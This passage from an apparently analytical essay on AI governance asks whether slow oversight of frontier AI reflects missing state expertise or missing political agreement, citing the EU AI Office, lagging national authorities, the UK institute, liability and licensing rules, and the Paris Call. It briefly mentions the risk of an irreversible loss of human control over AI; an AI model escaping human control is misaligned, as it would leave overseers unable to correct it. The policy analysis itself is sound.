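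The office has begun quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, within four weeks of getting the power, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned model security and outside evaluation, and others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November, about four months after the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their safety incidents. It wanted to know how many there had been and what the companies had changed since.

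National governments have done worse. Each EU country had until August 2025 to name an authority to enforce the Act. Fifteen months later, six had named none and ten had named one only provisionally, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek news report. Choosing an authority doesn't require knowing how AI works, so the technology's difficulty can't explain the delay.

### Expertise from the companies themselves

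Public bodies need people who understand frontier models, and most of those people work for the companies that build them. The World Economic Forum article says the AI Office must draw much of its expertise from the organisations it regulates, and attributes this to a gap in competence rather than a conspiracy. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish report, adds that rigid EU pay scales slow hiring. Anthropic offers about $400,000 for entry-level jobs, and at that salary the US centre's entire budget would pay for 25 people.

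Governments also depend on AI companies for tools. Britain's new biosecurity programme gets £165 million of public money, plus up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes*. This may be a sensible way to get the best tools for defending against biological threats, but a government that relies on two companies for those tools may hesitate to confront them.

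Regulators also depend on AI companies for information. Uuk describes an open letter from campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament, who point out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check these claims, for instance about computing power and test results. Outside experts could help. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the AI Office has a scientific panel of 60 and a channel for whistleblowers. Employees at AI companies can use the channel to tell officials things that a published risk report leaves out, provided they trust that doing so won't harm their careers.

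### Governments in a hurry

Governments have often acted faster. Congress authorised $700 billion to rescue the financial system on 3 October 2008, 18 days after Lehman Brothers collapsed and four days after the House had voted the plan down. In March 2020, the British Parliament passed its main coronavirus law in six days. The American law took about a sixth of the time of one doubling at today's rate, and the British law about a twentieth.

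Governments can also make treaties quickly. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. By the end of September, governments had adopted a convention requiring countries to notify one another of nuclear accidents that could spread radioactive material across borders, and it took effect a month later. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed it despite the Cold War.

Governments have moved fast on AI when they already had the powers to do so. Dagens PS reports that US export restrictions stopped Anthropic's Mythos model over concerns about its hacking abilities. On 22 October 2026, governments around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP, according to the Straits Times report on British funding.

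In nearly all these cases, though, the danger was already plain to everyone, which is the late stage of Collingridge's dilemma. In emergencies, governments also tend to spend money or shut things down. Setting up a competent testing agency takes longer, so a government that waits for a disaster may have broad powers and nobody who knows how to use them. Quick reactions are good enough for repairable damage, but they would be little help after an irreversible loss of control.

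Amodei likens embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who show that outsiders can follow a complicated, fast-moving industry if they are there all the time. Supervisors have a legal right to see a bank's records, and they look at how it manages its risks rather than checking every loan. But when Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review found that they had spotted serious weaknesses but hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough.

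Other rules require even less technical knowledge from officials. Under a liability law, a court decides who caused the damage once it has happened, with expert witnesses and as much time as it needs. Under a licensing law, the company has to prove that its model is safe, so a company that takes longer to do this delays only its own model. Amodei's proposed waiting period would require officials to check little more than when a company started using a model.

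Each of these rules has a weakness. A company that can pay at most $100 billion bears at most a fifth of the cost of a $500 billion disaster, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes. Licensing still requires someone to judge the company's proof. But these rules put most of the work on the companies, which have the staff to do it. This undermines the claim that officials must understand AI as well as its developers do before governments can control it.

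### Capacity or agreement

Whether governments mainly lack capacity or agreement depends partly on the government. The AI Office has legal powers that it could use more if it had more staff. Britain's institute has money and skill, but a bigger budget wouldn't let it test models that developers withhold. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, although OpenAI had let it test GPT-6 Astra the week before.

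The small US budget for testing AI is a political choice. A country whose companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI could afford more than $10 million a year to test it. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, WSOC-TV reports.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web, they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

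A shortage of officials can't explain much of this. Putting a date in a declaration requires no technical capacity, and the two missing governments have more AI expertise than most signatories. The 1986 nuclear convention contained a similar promise to share warnings, and both rival superpowers joined it within months. Chernobyl had brought them together, whereas the Paris Call followed no comparable disaster.

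The missing risk limits are harder to attribute to politics alone. Governments that agreed on everything else would still have to decide how much risk is too much and how to measure it. Britain's institute told the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that there is "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Governments cannot quickly close that gap in knowledge by voting or spending money.

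Even so, the bigger shortage is of political agreement. Governments already knew enough to set deadlines, make outside testing compulsory and pay for more inspectors, and the EU has done some of this. Burnham wants a G20 agreement on AI at a summit in November 2027 but admits that the world can't wait that long. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reports that EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in November 2026 and plan to return to it on 5 February. The gap between those meetings is about three quarters of a doubling time.

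American politics may soon show whether government oversight of AI is limited by a lack of political agreement or a lack of qualified staff. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres, and the EU hopes this will make a global deal easier, according to Uuk. If the new Congress passes a testing law while the agencies are still about as small as they are now, the obstacle was a lack of agreement. If tests then pile up because there aren't enough qualified people, capacity will have become the constraint.
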